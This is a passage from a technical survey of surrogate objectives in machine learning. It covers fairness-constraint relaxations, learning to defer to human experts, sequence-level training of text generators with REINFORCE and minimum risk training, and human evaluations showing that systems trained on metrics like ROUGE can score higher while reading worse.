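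SearchFair adds λ times a convex approximation of the *signed* violation to the training loss. When λ is zero, the model favours one group, and when λ is large enough, it usually favours the other. Lohaus and colleagues prove that the true violation changes continuously in between, so some λ makes it exactly zero. They find that value by binary search, repeatedly training a model, measuring the true violation from its actual decisions and adjusting λ. The approximation can be crude because the true violation determines when the search has succeeded.

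The proof assumes a strongly convex training objective, which deep networks do not have, and it does not guarantee accuracy. On the celebrity data, the linear model's error rose from 16% to 19%. On the US census, the linear models achieved parity by predicting a low income for almost everyone, and their error rose from 19% to 24%. Such predictions satisfy demographic parity but are useless, so the requirement has its own specification gap.

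In these experiments, Lohaus and colleagues chose settings such as the strength of regularisation by accuracy alone. When they instead chose the settings with the smallest true fairness violation among those that were accurate enough, the relaxed methods became about as fair as SearchFair on most datasets, though the linear model on the celebrity data still failed. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from measuring how fair the decisions are, whichever relaxation the training uses.

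A formal guarantee can also be of little use. An earlier method by Wu, Zhang and Wu gave upper and lower bounds on the true violation. On one synthetic dataset, Lohaus and colleagues found that no model could meet the method's constraints unless the permitted violation was above 1.13, even though a violation can never exceed 1.

### Closer approximations

The steep sigmoid did well in the example because its values are close to 0 or 1. If every value is within γ of the actual decision, each group's mean is within γ of its true rate, and the true violation is at most 2γ above the relaxed one. In the example γ is 0.007, so the true violation is at most 0.801.

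Yao and colleagues state a tighter bound, γ plus half the relaxed violation. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) states another, γ plus the full relaxed violation. The example contradicts both, because the bounds are 0.401 and 0.795 and the true violation is 0.8.

The approach still helps in practice. In Yao and colleagues' tests of linear classifiers on US census data, the true violation was 0.182 without a constraint, 0.060 with the linear relaxation, 0.033 with the plain sigmoid and 0.029 with a sigmoid whose steepness they tuned. Accuracy fell from 83.8% without a constraint to 80.5% with the tuned sigmoid. On criminal records, the violation was 0.030 with the tuned sigmoid and 0.039 with the linear relaxation, a difference smaller than the standard deviations of about 0.02.

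Khatti and colleagues studied a requirement modelled on the four-fifths rule in US employment law, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. In the twenty-person example, the plain sigmoid gives a ratio of 0.99, while the true ratio is 0.11. When they trained models with the plain sigmoid in the constraint, the decisions fell well short of the imposed limit. Multiplying the scores by 50 before applying the sigmoid made the actual ratio nearly equal to the limit. On the US census data, meeting both this requirement and a second fairness constraint reduced accuracy to 75.7%, about the same as predicting a low income for everybody.

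If the curve is very steep, its gradient is again close to zero for most scores, though Khatti and colleagues had no trouble training with theirs. Kim and colleagues use a ramp that is 0 for negative scores, rises in a straight line to 1 at a score of τ, and stays there. With τ at 0.1 or less, it gives the exact rates in the example. They prove that, with enough data, a model trained under this constraint will very likely exceed the permitted violation by at most an arbitrarily small margin. The ramp is not convex, but ordinary gradient descent worked well in their experiments. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) reports that there is still no standard way to train deep networks under constraints of any kind.

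### When to hand over a case

A model that can defer either answers or passes the case to an expert. Let h be the model's answer, m the expert's and y the correct one, and let 1[·] be 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The *system loss* is

1[model answers] × 1[h ≠ y] + 1[model defers] × 1[m ≠ y]

The best rule is to defer when the expert is more likely to be right than the most probable label is. The penalty for deferring therefore varies with the expert's skill on each case, unlike the penalty for abstaining under the Lovász hinge.

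One early surrogate treats the model and the expert as a mixture. If d is the probability of deferring and q_y the model's probability for the correct label, the loss is

(1 − d) × (−ln q_y) + d × 1[m ≠ y]

This loss compares the model's cross-entropy with the expert's error rate, which are on different scales. Suppose one of two labels has probability 0.9 and the expert is right 80% of the time. The model would make half as many mistakes as the expert, but its lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.325 and the expert's error rate is 0.2, so minimising the loss makes the model defer. On training data that a network has memorised, the mismatch instead discourages deferring, because the cross-entropy falls to zero. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) reports that a network trained with this loss on the CIFAR-10 images never deferred.

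Their own surrogate treats deferral as an extra class. The network has one output per label and one more for deferring, written ⊥, and a softmax turns them all into probabilities q. The loss is

−ln q_y − 1[m = y] ln q_⊥

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, and the second rewards deferring when the expert is right. Let p_i be the true probability of label i and r the probability that the expert is right. The expected loss is then

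−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ − r ln q_⊥

The loss is lowest when each q is proportional to its weight. The weights pᵢ and r sum to 1 + r, so qᵢ = pᵢ/(1 + r) and q_⊥ = r/(1 + r). All the outputs have the same denominator, so the largest one indicates the best decision and the surrogate is consistent. For example, if the labels have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the expert is right 80% of the time, the best outputs are 0.39, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.44, and the model defers. If the expert is right 60% of the time, q_⊥ is 0.38 and the most likely label gets 0.44, so the model answers.

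Mozannar and Sontag compared this surrogate with another consistent method. That method trains one model to classify and a second to predict whether the expert will be right, then defers to the expert when the second model is more confident than the first. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 images with a simulated expert whose answers follow those of real annotators. The expert alone is right 95.2% of the time.

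| Method | Cases deferred | Accuracy when the model answers | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New surrogate | 48.3% | 99.2% | 96.3% |
| New surrogate, deferral learned in a final stage | 39.2% | 98.1% | 96.0% |
| Separate confidence estimates | 20.5% | 96.1% | 95.1% |

The best system beat the expert by about one percentage point but still handed nearly half the images to the expert. Its figures imply that the expert was right on about 93% of those images, so they were harder than average. The advantage over separate models can be much larger when data are scarce. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five of the ten classes perfectly, the new surrogate reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the separate models.

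### Deferral with a limited model

As with ordinary classification, the consistency proof assumes that the model can produce any outputs. Suppose 60% of scans come from healthy patients, whom a radiologist always diagnoses correctly, and 40% show a disease that the radiologist always misses. The model can tell the two kinds apart when it decides whether to defer, but its classifier is so limited that it must give the same diagnosis for every scan. Together, the model and the radiologist would still make no errors if the model deferred every scan of a healthy patient and answered "diseased" for the rest.

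Minimising Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate does not find it. The term −ln q_y applies even to scans that the model hands over, so the classifier has to fit all the labels, 60% of which are "healthy". The model correctly defers on the healthy patients but calls everyone else healthy. The system gets 40% of cases wrong, no better than the radiologist alone.

Mozannar and Sontag let designers multiply the first term by a weight α when the expert is right. Setting α to zero solves the example, because the classifier then ignores the cases that the expert can handle. In 200 synthetic problems with linear models, this version beat separate confidence estimates by 6.4 percentage points on average, while weights of 0.5 and 1 gave no advantage. But with α = 0, the loss is no longer consistent. If the model would be right 90% of the time and the expert 60%, independently, the most likely label gets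 a weight of only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and deferral gets 0.6. The model therefore defers, which raises the error rate from 10% to 40%.

A surrogate is *realizable-consistent* for a class of models if minimising it finds an error-free system whenever the class contains one. This is a narrower guarantee than an H-consistency bound, which also covers classes with no error-free system. The mixture loss is realizable-consistent for linear models and neural networks but inconsistent in general, whereas Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate is consistent in general but not realizable-consistent for those classes.

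Later researchers have tried to get both properties at once. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes a surrogate that is realizable-consistent, but its designers could not determine whether it was also consistent in the ordinary sense. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), other losses from 2023 have both properties when deferring carries a fixed penalty. But if that penalty is positive, a system with zero loss never defers, so the guarantee does not cover cases like the scans.

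*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* also proves realizable consistency for two-stage losses, where the classifier is trained first and the deferral rule afterwards. Two-stage training would not help with the scans, because the classifier would already be fixed to predict "healthy" before the deferral rule was trained. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends consistency bounds to systems in which the available experts change over time.

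### Counting the final decisions

When a poor surrogate for deferral lowers accuracy, an ordinary test of the whole system shows the drop. The failure of a fairness surrogate is easier to miss, because the training software can report a violation of zero even when the groups' decision rates differ by 80 percentage points. The only reliable way to check fairness is to count the actual decisions for people whose data was not used in training.

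Fairness also has to be measured for the whole system, including the person's decisions. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on a task where either a classifier or a simulated expert labelled tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. They measured how much more often harmless tweets were flagged if they were in African-American English. The difference in rates was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the expert. The difference rose to 0.449, about twice the classifier's, when the system deferred according to separate confidence estimates.

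Small groups make the measured difference imprecise. Yao and colleagues bound its variance by a quarter of (1/n_A + 1/n_B), where n_A and n_B are the group sizes. With 10,000 people in one group and 100 in the other, the standard error can be as high as five percentage points, so a perfectly fair classifier could easily show a gap of that size.

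## Training text generators on a whole-sequence score

The fairness and deferral surrogates make a decision differentiable by replacing it with a value that varies smoothly. This is hard to do for a sentence, because it is a series of discrete word choices and a metric such as BLEU scores them all together. Researchers who want to train on such a metric usually leave it unchanged, sample sentences from the model, and train the model to raise the average score.

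### Predicting the next word

A text generator writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the input and the text so far. Standard training, known as *maximum likelihood*, minimises

−Σ ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

over the reference texts, which is cross-entropy at every position. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described two mismatches between this loss and the way people use and judge the model.

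Training a text generator to predict each reference token creates two mismatches with how it is evaluated and used. First, the loss is computed on each token separately, while the metric is computed on the finished text. If the reference has "house" and the model gives that word a probability of 0.6, the loss is the same whether the other 0.4 goes to "home" or to "aardvark". Second, the model always continues the reference text during training but continues its own text in use. After one mistake, it may be continuing text unlike any in the training data, so mistakes can build up. Ranzato and colleagues call this second mismatch *exposure bias*.

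An unrestricted model at the exact minimum of the token-level loss would have no exposure bias. Its probabilities would match those of the reference texts, so it would never write an opening that no reference could have. Exposure bias therefore comes from imperfect fit. Even with correct probabilities, a system has to choose a single output, and the most likely text does not always have the highest expected score. Most systems still look for likely text. *Greedy* generation takes the most likely token at each step, and *beam search* keeps several partial texts and returns the most likely one it finds.

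### The expected score and its gradient

Let r(y) be the score of a complete output y, such as its BLEU. The expected score is

J(θ) = Σ p(y) r(y)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs and p(y) depends on the parameters θ. The gradient of p(y) equals p(y) times the gradient of ln p(y), so

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇p(y) = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇ln p(y)

The last expression is an average over the model's own outputs, so we can estimate it by drawing one output, scoring it, and multiplying the score by the gradient of the output's log-probability. This does not require differentiating r. Ronald Williams published the method, called REINFORCE, in 1992. Each step resembles a maximum-likelihood step on a sentence the model generated, weighted by the sentence's score.

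Suppose a model has three possible outputs, each with an adjustable number (a *logit*), and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The gradient of the expected score J with respect to output k's logit is p_k(r_k − J), where p_k is the output's probability and r_k is its score.

| Output | Probability | Score | Gradient for its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.096 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.042 |
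| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.054 |

The expected score is 0.36. Training lowers A's logit because A scores below that average, and raises the other two. C is by far the best output, but its gradient is only slightly larger than B's because the model rarely produces it. If C's probability were 0.001, with A still twice as likely as B, C's gradient would be 0.0006 and B's would be 0.066. Under maximum likelihood with C as the reference, the gradient for C's logit would be 0.999. Soft Dice also gives a very small gradient when the model is confidently wrong.

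A single draw can also point the wrong way. The model draws A 60% of the time, and because A's score is positive, the update then raises the logit of the worst output, by 0.08 times the learning rate. Only the average over many draws is −0.096. The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline* b from the score. As long as b does not depend on the output drawn, the average gradient stays the same, because

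Σ p(y) b ∇ln p(y) = b ∇Σ p(y) = b ∇1 = 0

With b = 0.36, drawing A lowers its logit, and the standard deviation of the update to that logit falls from 0.23 to 0.08.

This relaxation is exact for an unrestricted model. The expected score is an average over outputs, so, as with soft Dice, it is highest when all the probability is on the best output. (If the reference is uncertain, r is the score averaged over the possible references.) Any loss for such a model therefore comes from training that doesn't reach this optimum. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word sentences, so the model never draws most of them, and those it never draws contribute nothing to the estimated gradient.

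### Starting from maximum likelihood

Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE to work from a random starting point. A random model hesitates between about 10,000 words at each step, and a good language model on their data between about 50. Their method, MIXER, therefore starts with maximum likelihood and hands over gradually:

1. Train the model with maximum likelihood.
2. Keep that loss for most of each sentence, but let the model write the last two or three words itself and train those with REINFORCE.
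3. Move the switching point two or three words earlier and repeat, until REINFORCE covers the whole sentence.

The table shows test scores with greedy generation. ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference's two-word phrases that appear in the output. The middle column shows scores for an older remedy for exposure bias, which sometimes feeds the model its own previous word but still trains it to predict the next reference word.

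| Task | Maximum likelihood | Own words as input | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

In translation, the older remedy raised BLEU by 2.4 points, compared with MIXER's 3.0, without using BLEU in training, so most of MIXER's gain may have come from reducing exposure bias. On headlines, the older remedy lowered the score, possibly because its training targets can be wrong for the text the model has written so far. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the target for the next word is "walk" again.

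The choice of training metric also mattered. The headline model scored 8.16 BLEU when trained with maximum likelihood, 5.80 when trained on ROUGE-2, and 9.32 when trained on BLEU.

### Minimum risk training

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, replaced the single draw with a set of candidates. For each training sentence they drew 100 translations from the model, removed duplicates and added the reference. They then minimised the expected loss over this set, with the probabilities

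Q(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

The exponent α controls how sharp Q is. The best value tested was 0.005, which makes Q almost flat. If two candidates have log-probabilities of −10 and −60, the first is about 5 × 10²¹ times likelier under the model, but Q gives them weights of 0.56 and 0.44. Training therefore raises the probability of a good candidate strongly relative to the others, however low its probability was, as long as it is in the candidate set. The reference is always included in that set.

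Minimum risk training no longer maximises the expected score. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen et al., 2019) gives an example with three outputs whose probabilities are θ, 2θ² and 1 − θ − 2θ², and whose scores are 1, 0 and 0.5. The expected score is highest at θ = 0.25, but minimum risk training with two samples and α = 1 settles at about θ = 0.295. This lowers the expected score only slightly, from 0.5625 to 0.560. The shortfall also depends on the formula that ties the three probabilities together. If each output had its own free logit, no update could lower the logit of the best output.

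On five Chinese–English test sets, minimum risk training raised BLEU by 5.2 to 7.2 points over maximum likelihood. The gains were 1.4 points for English–French and 1.6 for English–German. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Chinese–English gains were larger because the data had four reference translations per sentence instead of one, and because the two languages differ more.

Some of the gain may come from longer output. BLEU penalises translations that are too short, and maximum likelihood models often produce them. In *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Neubig, 2016), a Japanese–English system's output was 10% shorter than the references and had a BLEU of 22.9. A bonus for longer sentences, applied only during beam search, raised BLEU to 24.7. Minimum risk training without the bonus reached 25.7. Across seven versions of the system, the bonus alone achieved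 between 56% and 79% of the gain from minimum risk training.

### Self-critical training

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, used REINFORCE with a simple baseline, the score of the model's greedy output. Training raises the probability of a sampled caption only if it scores higher than the greedy caption, which is the one the system would currently deliver. In the three-output example, the greedy output is A, so the baseline is 0.2. Drawing A changes nothing, and drawing B or C raises the probability of the output drawn.

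The main metric was CIDEr, which compares a caption's phrases with those in several human captions and gives rarer phrases more weight. Over four random seeds, an attention-based model averaged 110.4 when trained with no baseline, 113.2 with a learned baseline and 113.8 with the self-critical one. Four such models combined scored 114.7 on the public leaderboard, where the previous best was 104.9.

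They also trained a simpler model on each of four overlap metrics in turn. Each column of numbers belongs to one trained model:

| Test score | Maximum likelihood | Trained on CIDEr | Trained on BLEU | Trained on ROUGE-L | Trained on METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 90.9 | 106.3 | 94.4 | 97.7 | 80.5 |
| BLEU | 28.6 | 31.9 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 25.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 52.3 | 54.3 | 53.9 | 55.4 | 51.3 |
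| METEOR | 24.1 | 25.5 | 24.6 | 24.5 | 25.9 |

Each metric was highest for the model trained on it, as with the segmentation losses that Berman and colleagues compared. Training on CIDEr improved all four metrics. Training on METEOR lowered the other three, even though all four are meant to measure the quality of the same captions.

### Smaller gains on stronger translators

The early experiments that found large gains in translation used recurrent networks. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) tested the same approach on Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The last column of BLEU scores is for models trained with 30% of the objective's weight on maximum likelihood.

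| Translation | Maximum likelihood | Expected BLEU | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 27.02 | 27.23 | 27.48 |
| English–Chinese | 34.12 | 34.47 | 34.63 |
| Chinese–English | 24.29 | 24.72 | 25.04 |

Sampling the training translations at random scored about 0.2 points higher than taking them from beam search, which tends to return near-copies of one sentence. A learned baseline made no difference, unlike in captioning. Wu and colleagues suggest that a translation model concentrates its probability on so few sentences that the gradient estimate has little noise for a baseline to remove.

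The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) concluded that reinforcement learning had trouble improving on strong recent systems, especially those trained with extra back-translated data. Wu and colleagues did gain 0.6 points on such a system, from 26.13 to 26.73, but this was far less than the seven points gained in the first Chinese–English experiments.

Part of the remaining difficulty is that these methods train on a slightly different score from the one researchers report. Researchers report BLEU for a whole test set, pooling the phrase counts of all its sentences, while training usually averages the BLEU of single sentences. Pooled IoU differs from IoU averaged over images in the same way. In *Using Context in Neural Machine Translation Training Objectives*, Saunders, Stahlberg and Byrne (2020) grouped sentences into small documents and scored each document as a unit. They drew several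 translations of every sentence and sorted them by quality. They put the best translation of each sentence into one document, the second-best into another, and so on, so that the documents' scores differed clearly.

The English–German system started at 42.7 BLEU. Minimum risk training with eight samples per sentence raised this to 43.5 with sentence scores and up to 43.9 with document scores. With four samples, sentence scores gave 42.6, which was no improvement, and document scores gave 43.4. Further maximum likelihood training on the same data lowered BLEU to between 40.0 and 41.0, which is good evidence that the improvement came from the objective and not just the extra data.

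The mismatch did more harm with translation edit rate, which measures how much editing is needed to turn the output into the reference. Training on the sentence-level rate raised the error from 39.2 to between 39.4 and 40.5, while training on the document-level rate lowered it slightly, to about 39. Similarly, Shen and colleagues had found that training on sentence-level edit rate gave a slightly worse edit rate than training on BLEU (53.83 against 53.48).

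### Does the reward do the work?

Choshen and colleagues suspected that much of the gain had little to do with the score. They trained a German–English Transformer with an expected-BLEU reward, and its BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every output a reward of 1, BLEU rose to 30.72.

A constant reward gives an average gradient of zero, by the same argument as for the baseline, but individual updates are not zero. If a token has a probability of 0.9, 90% of draws raise its logit by 0.1 and 10% lower it by 0.9. These changes cancel out over many draws, but if each context comes up only a few times in training, the updates will mostly be increases. Likely tokens therefore tend to become likelier, which Choshen and colleagues call the *peakiness effect*. In their translation system, the average entropy of the next-token probabilities fell from 3.45 to 2.82 after training with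 the BLEU reward.

They also simulated a single next-token choice among 30,715 tokens, starting from the probabilities of a real translation model. The best token had a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were initially most likely had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. The best token became the most likely within 100,000 steps only if it had started second. If it started below fourth, its probability had barely risen after a million steps, which they estimate is about the length of real training. In their translation system, when the reference token was not already the most likely, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time. The simulation illustrates how slowly training raises the probability of an unlikely output, but it treats each context in isolation, whereas a real network can apply what it learns in one context to others.

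*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) reports a wider set of experiments in reply, with three runs of each reinforcement method. In one setting, a model already trained on the IWSLT14 collection of translated talks continued training on the same data. In the other, a model trained on the WMT15 data had to adapt to the talks. The table shows BLEU with greedy generation.

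| Further training | Same data | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.49 | 19.74 |
| Expected BLEU, one sample | 33.84 | 22.34 |
| The same, with an average-score baseline | 34.20 | 24.31 |
| Constant reward | 33.53 | 19.74 |
| Minimum risk, five samples | 34.52 | 26.98 |
| Maximum likelihood on the talks | n/a | 28.25 |

On the same data, training with a constant reward barely improved BLEU. But that run hardly tests the peakiness explanation, because it raised the total probability of the ten most likely tokens by only 1.4%, compared with 11.5% for the BLEU reward. Two other runs are more informative. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the samples more varied, roughly halved the sharpening and gave the same BLEU (33.88). Minimum risk training sharpened the model only slightly more than plain REINFORCE did but improved BLEU three times as much.

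In the new domain, the constant reward sharpened the model more than the BLEU reward did but did not improve its score. The score with the constant reward is identical to the starting model's in every run, probably because scores fell during training and the starting model remained the best version.

There is also a general reason to doubt that sharpening is enough. Making every distribution evenly sharper does not change which token is most likely, so it cannot change a greedy translation. It can still change the result of beam search, which compares products of probabilities.

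The experiment by Choshen and colleagues shows that a gain in BLEU doesn't prove the model learned from BLEU. But the whole gain was only 0.4 points, on data the model already knew, so the experiment can't show that rewards are useless where there is more to learn. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's new-domain result establishes that the reward can carry information. It is weaker evidence on whether BLEU is a better objective than likelihood, because they calculated the reward from reference translations that the starting model had never seen. Ordinary maximum likelihood on those references reached 28.25, more than any of the methods that trained on BLEU itself. In this case, the relaxation gap of maximum likelihood was evidently smaller than the fitting gap of the methods meant to avoid it. Kiegeland and Kreutzer make the narrower claim that training on rewards is most useful when people can score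 outputs but can't provide references.

### Applying the score at generation time

A model that trained with maximum likelihood can also use the metric when it chooses its output. *Minimum Bayes risk decoding*, which *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) traces to work by Kumar and Byrne in 2004, returns the output with the lowest expected loss under the model's own probabilities. The common version has three steps:

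1. Draw a number of outputs from the model.
2. Score each one against all the others, treating each of the others in turn as if it were the reference.
3. Return the output with the highest average score.

Suppose a model gives one translation a probability of 0.4 and two others 0.3 each. The two others are worded almost alike and score 0.8 against each other, but only 0.1 against the first. If an exact match scores 1, the first translation has an expected score of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46. Each of the others has an expected score of 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, so either is a better choice than the most likely translation.

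This is a plug-in rule, like RankSEG for image masks, so it needs no retraining when the metric changes, but it depends on how good the model's probabilities are. It can also only return a text that the model has sampled. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* avoids that limit for answers with a simple structure, such as sets, by calculating the best answer directly from the samples, and reports better results than choosing among the sampled texts.

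Minimum Bayes risk decoding with 100 samples generates 100 outputs and makes 9,900 comparisons for every input, whereas minimum risk training needs samples only during training. On 20 graphics processors, Shen and colleagues trained with maximum likelihood for about 20 hours before performance peaked, then with minimum risk training for about 30 more to get most of the further gain. Translation then took the same amount of computation as before. Minimum risk training is the better choice for a system that will translate millions of sentences, and minimum Bayes risk decoding is better for one that will translate a few thousand or whose metric may change.

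It is harder to say whether training on the score or minimum Bayes risk decoding has the larger effect, because the training studies above compared their models with greedy generation or beam search, not with a maximum likelihood model that used minimum Bayes risk decoding. Choshen and colleagues argue that if training only reorders the model's few likeliest outputs, reranking those outputs could do the same job more easily. The two approaches can also be combined. A 2024 method ranks a model's outputs by minimum Bayes risk and then trains the model to prefer the highest-ranked ones, so that it needs only one output per input afterwards.

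### Large language models since 2025

Most recent work on translation uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a version of REINFORCE that draws several outputs for the same input. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) explains that GRPO normalises each output's reward within its group, which removes the need for a second network to estimate a baseline. If four translations score 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, their average is 0.45, so training makes the first two less likely and the other two more likely. A constant reward produces no update because every output's reward equals the group's average, so the simplest form of the peakiness effect cannot occur.

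Some of these systems still train directly on overlap with a reference. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), on legal texts, rewards translation quality using chrF, which counts shared character sequences. Training was unstable until the researchers lowered the learning rate. In *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (2025), rewarding BLEU did not produce the largest improvement in COMET, a learned metric of translation quality. Caption metrics had disagreed in a similar way ten years earlier. Other systems apply the same gradient to learned rewards. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes models that became repetitive late in training, so the developers added a penalty for repetition.

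Minimum risk training is also being used again. In *Enhancing Small Language Models for Power Outage Report Generation*, Phan, Abebe and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, to convert reports of power cuts into a standard XML format. The loss was 1 minus sentence BLEU. Accuracy rose from 28.9% to 50.7% on the text and from 3.6% to 87.2% on the XML tags.

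Phan and colleagues compared the result only with the original model, which had no training on the format. Maximum-likelihood training on the same 1,000 pairs of reports might have taught it the tags just as well. They also do not say how they divided those pairs between training and testing, so some of the improvement could come from memorisation.

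## Human judgements of systems trained on an automatic score

If training raises a system's score but people don't like its output any better, the shortfall is a specification gap, not a relaxation gap. Several studies have looked for this gap by asking people to rate the output of systems trained on BLEU, ROUGE or a learned metric. The output of some systems improved, some stayed the same, and some became nearly unreadable.

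### A higher BLEU and the same ratings

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, trained a translator with maximum likelihood and then refined it on a mixture of likelihood and a reward similar to BLEU. The reward, GLEU, is the number of phrases of one to four tokens that the output shares with the reference, divided by the number of such phrases in the longer of the two.

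For English–French, people fluent in both languages rated four translations of each of 500 sentences side by side, on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Each neural system in the table combines eight models.

| Translation | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, maximum likelihood | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, refined on the reward | 41.16 | 4.44 |
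| Human reference | n/a | 4.82 |

Refinement raised BLEU by 0.81 and lowered the rating by 0.02. Wu and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- 500 sentences may be too few.
- A gain of 0.81 BLEU, which is what remained after combining the models, may be too small for raters to notice.
- BLEU may not match what people perceive as quality.

A rough calculation helps weigh the first two. The step from the phrase-based to the neural system added 3.35 BLEU and 0.59 rating points. At that rate, a gain of 0.81 BLEU would add about 0.14 rating points. If the difference between a sentence's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1, the average difference over 500 sentences has a standard error of 0.045, and the test would probably have detected such a gain. With a standard deviation of 2, the test could easily have missed it. The rate is also uncertain, because a BLEU point gained by changing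 the whole architecture may raise ratings more than one gained by training on BLEU.

Some of the gain in BLEU could also be obtained without training on the reward. Adjusting beam search for length and for coverage of the source sentence added up to 1.1 BLEU to an unrefined model but only about 0.2 to a refined one. Wu and colleagues think refinement had already taught the model not to leave out parts of the source sentence. They dropped refinement from their experiments on Google's production data because they were unsure whether it improved translation or only BLEU.

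### Summaries that score well and read badly

The ratings were much less ambiguous in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017), which trained a system to summarise news articles. Training started with maximum likelihood and continued with self-critical training, with ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the summary and the reference, with gaps allowed. For 100 articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which system had written it.

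| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The system trained only on ROUGE-L had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the lowest human ratings. The most common fault in its summaries was a string of broken sentences at the end. One summary, of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, ends "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." That summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the maximum likelihood summary of the same article scored 41.6. When the reward was ROUGE-2, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

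Adding the likelihood loss repaired this because that loss depends on how people continue a sentence. Suppose a model trained on ROUGE-L puts a full stop after "Lewis Hamilton has" with probability 0.9. The broken sentence hardly affects ROUGE-L, but whenever a human-written summary continues with "won", that word has a probability of at most 0.1, so its likelihood loss is at least ln 10, or about 2.3.

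The likelihood loss also restrains the model more strongly as its predictions move away from human writing. The second stage of training starts where this loss is close to its minimum and its gradient is close to zero, so small changes meet little resistance. The model can still learn to pick more relevant content, but it can't drift far into fragments. Paulus and colleagues gave the likelihood loss a weight of 0.0016 and the reward term a weight of 0.9984 to allow for the different sizes of the two terms.

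However, a mixed loss may not always be enough, because exposure bias weakens its restraint once the model's own summary has strayed from anything a person would write. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) describes all its reinforcement experiments as using a mixed loss. Training with ROUGE-L as the reward raised the ROUGE-L score from 37.44 to 41.60, but readability, which three English speakers rated on a similar scale for 50 articles, fell from 7.07 to 2.14. Summaries often began sensibly and became meaningless as they went on.

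Scialom and colleagues had better results with a reward that combined ROUGE-L with a measure of how well a question-answering system performed. The system had to answer questions about the article from the summary alone. They chose the weights in the reward to fit human ratings from the study by Paulus and colleagues. Readability was 6.96, close to the starting model's, and relevance rose from 5.82 to 6.21. These runs gave the likelihood loss half the total weight, which may have contributed to the improvement.

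### Rewards learned from people's ratings

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, learned the whole reward from ratings. Their data were crowd workers' ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. A network reads an article and a summary and outputs a score r. Given two summaries of the same article, the network's probability that people prefer the first is

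e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

and training raises this probability whenever the first summary has the higher rating. On summaries outside the training data, the score had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the ratings, compared with 0.27 for ROUGE-L.

They then changed the reward for the part of an existing summariser that selects sentences. Three people rated the resulting summaries of 20 articles, apparently on a scale from 1 to 3.

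| Reward | ROUGE-L | Average rating | Articles on which it was rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned from ratings | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

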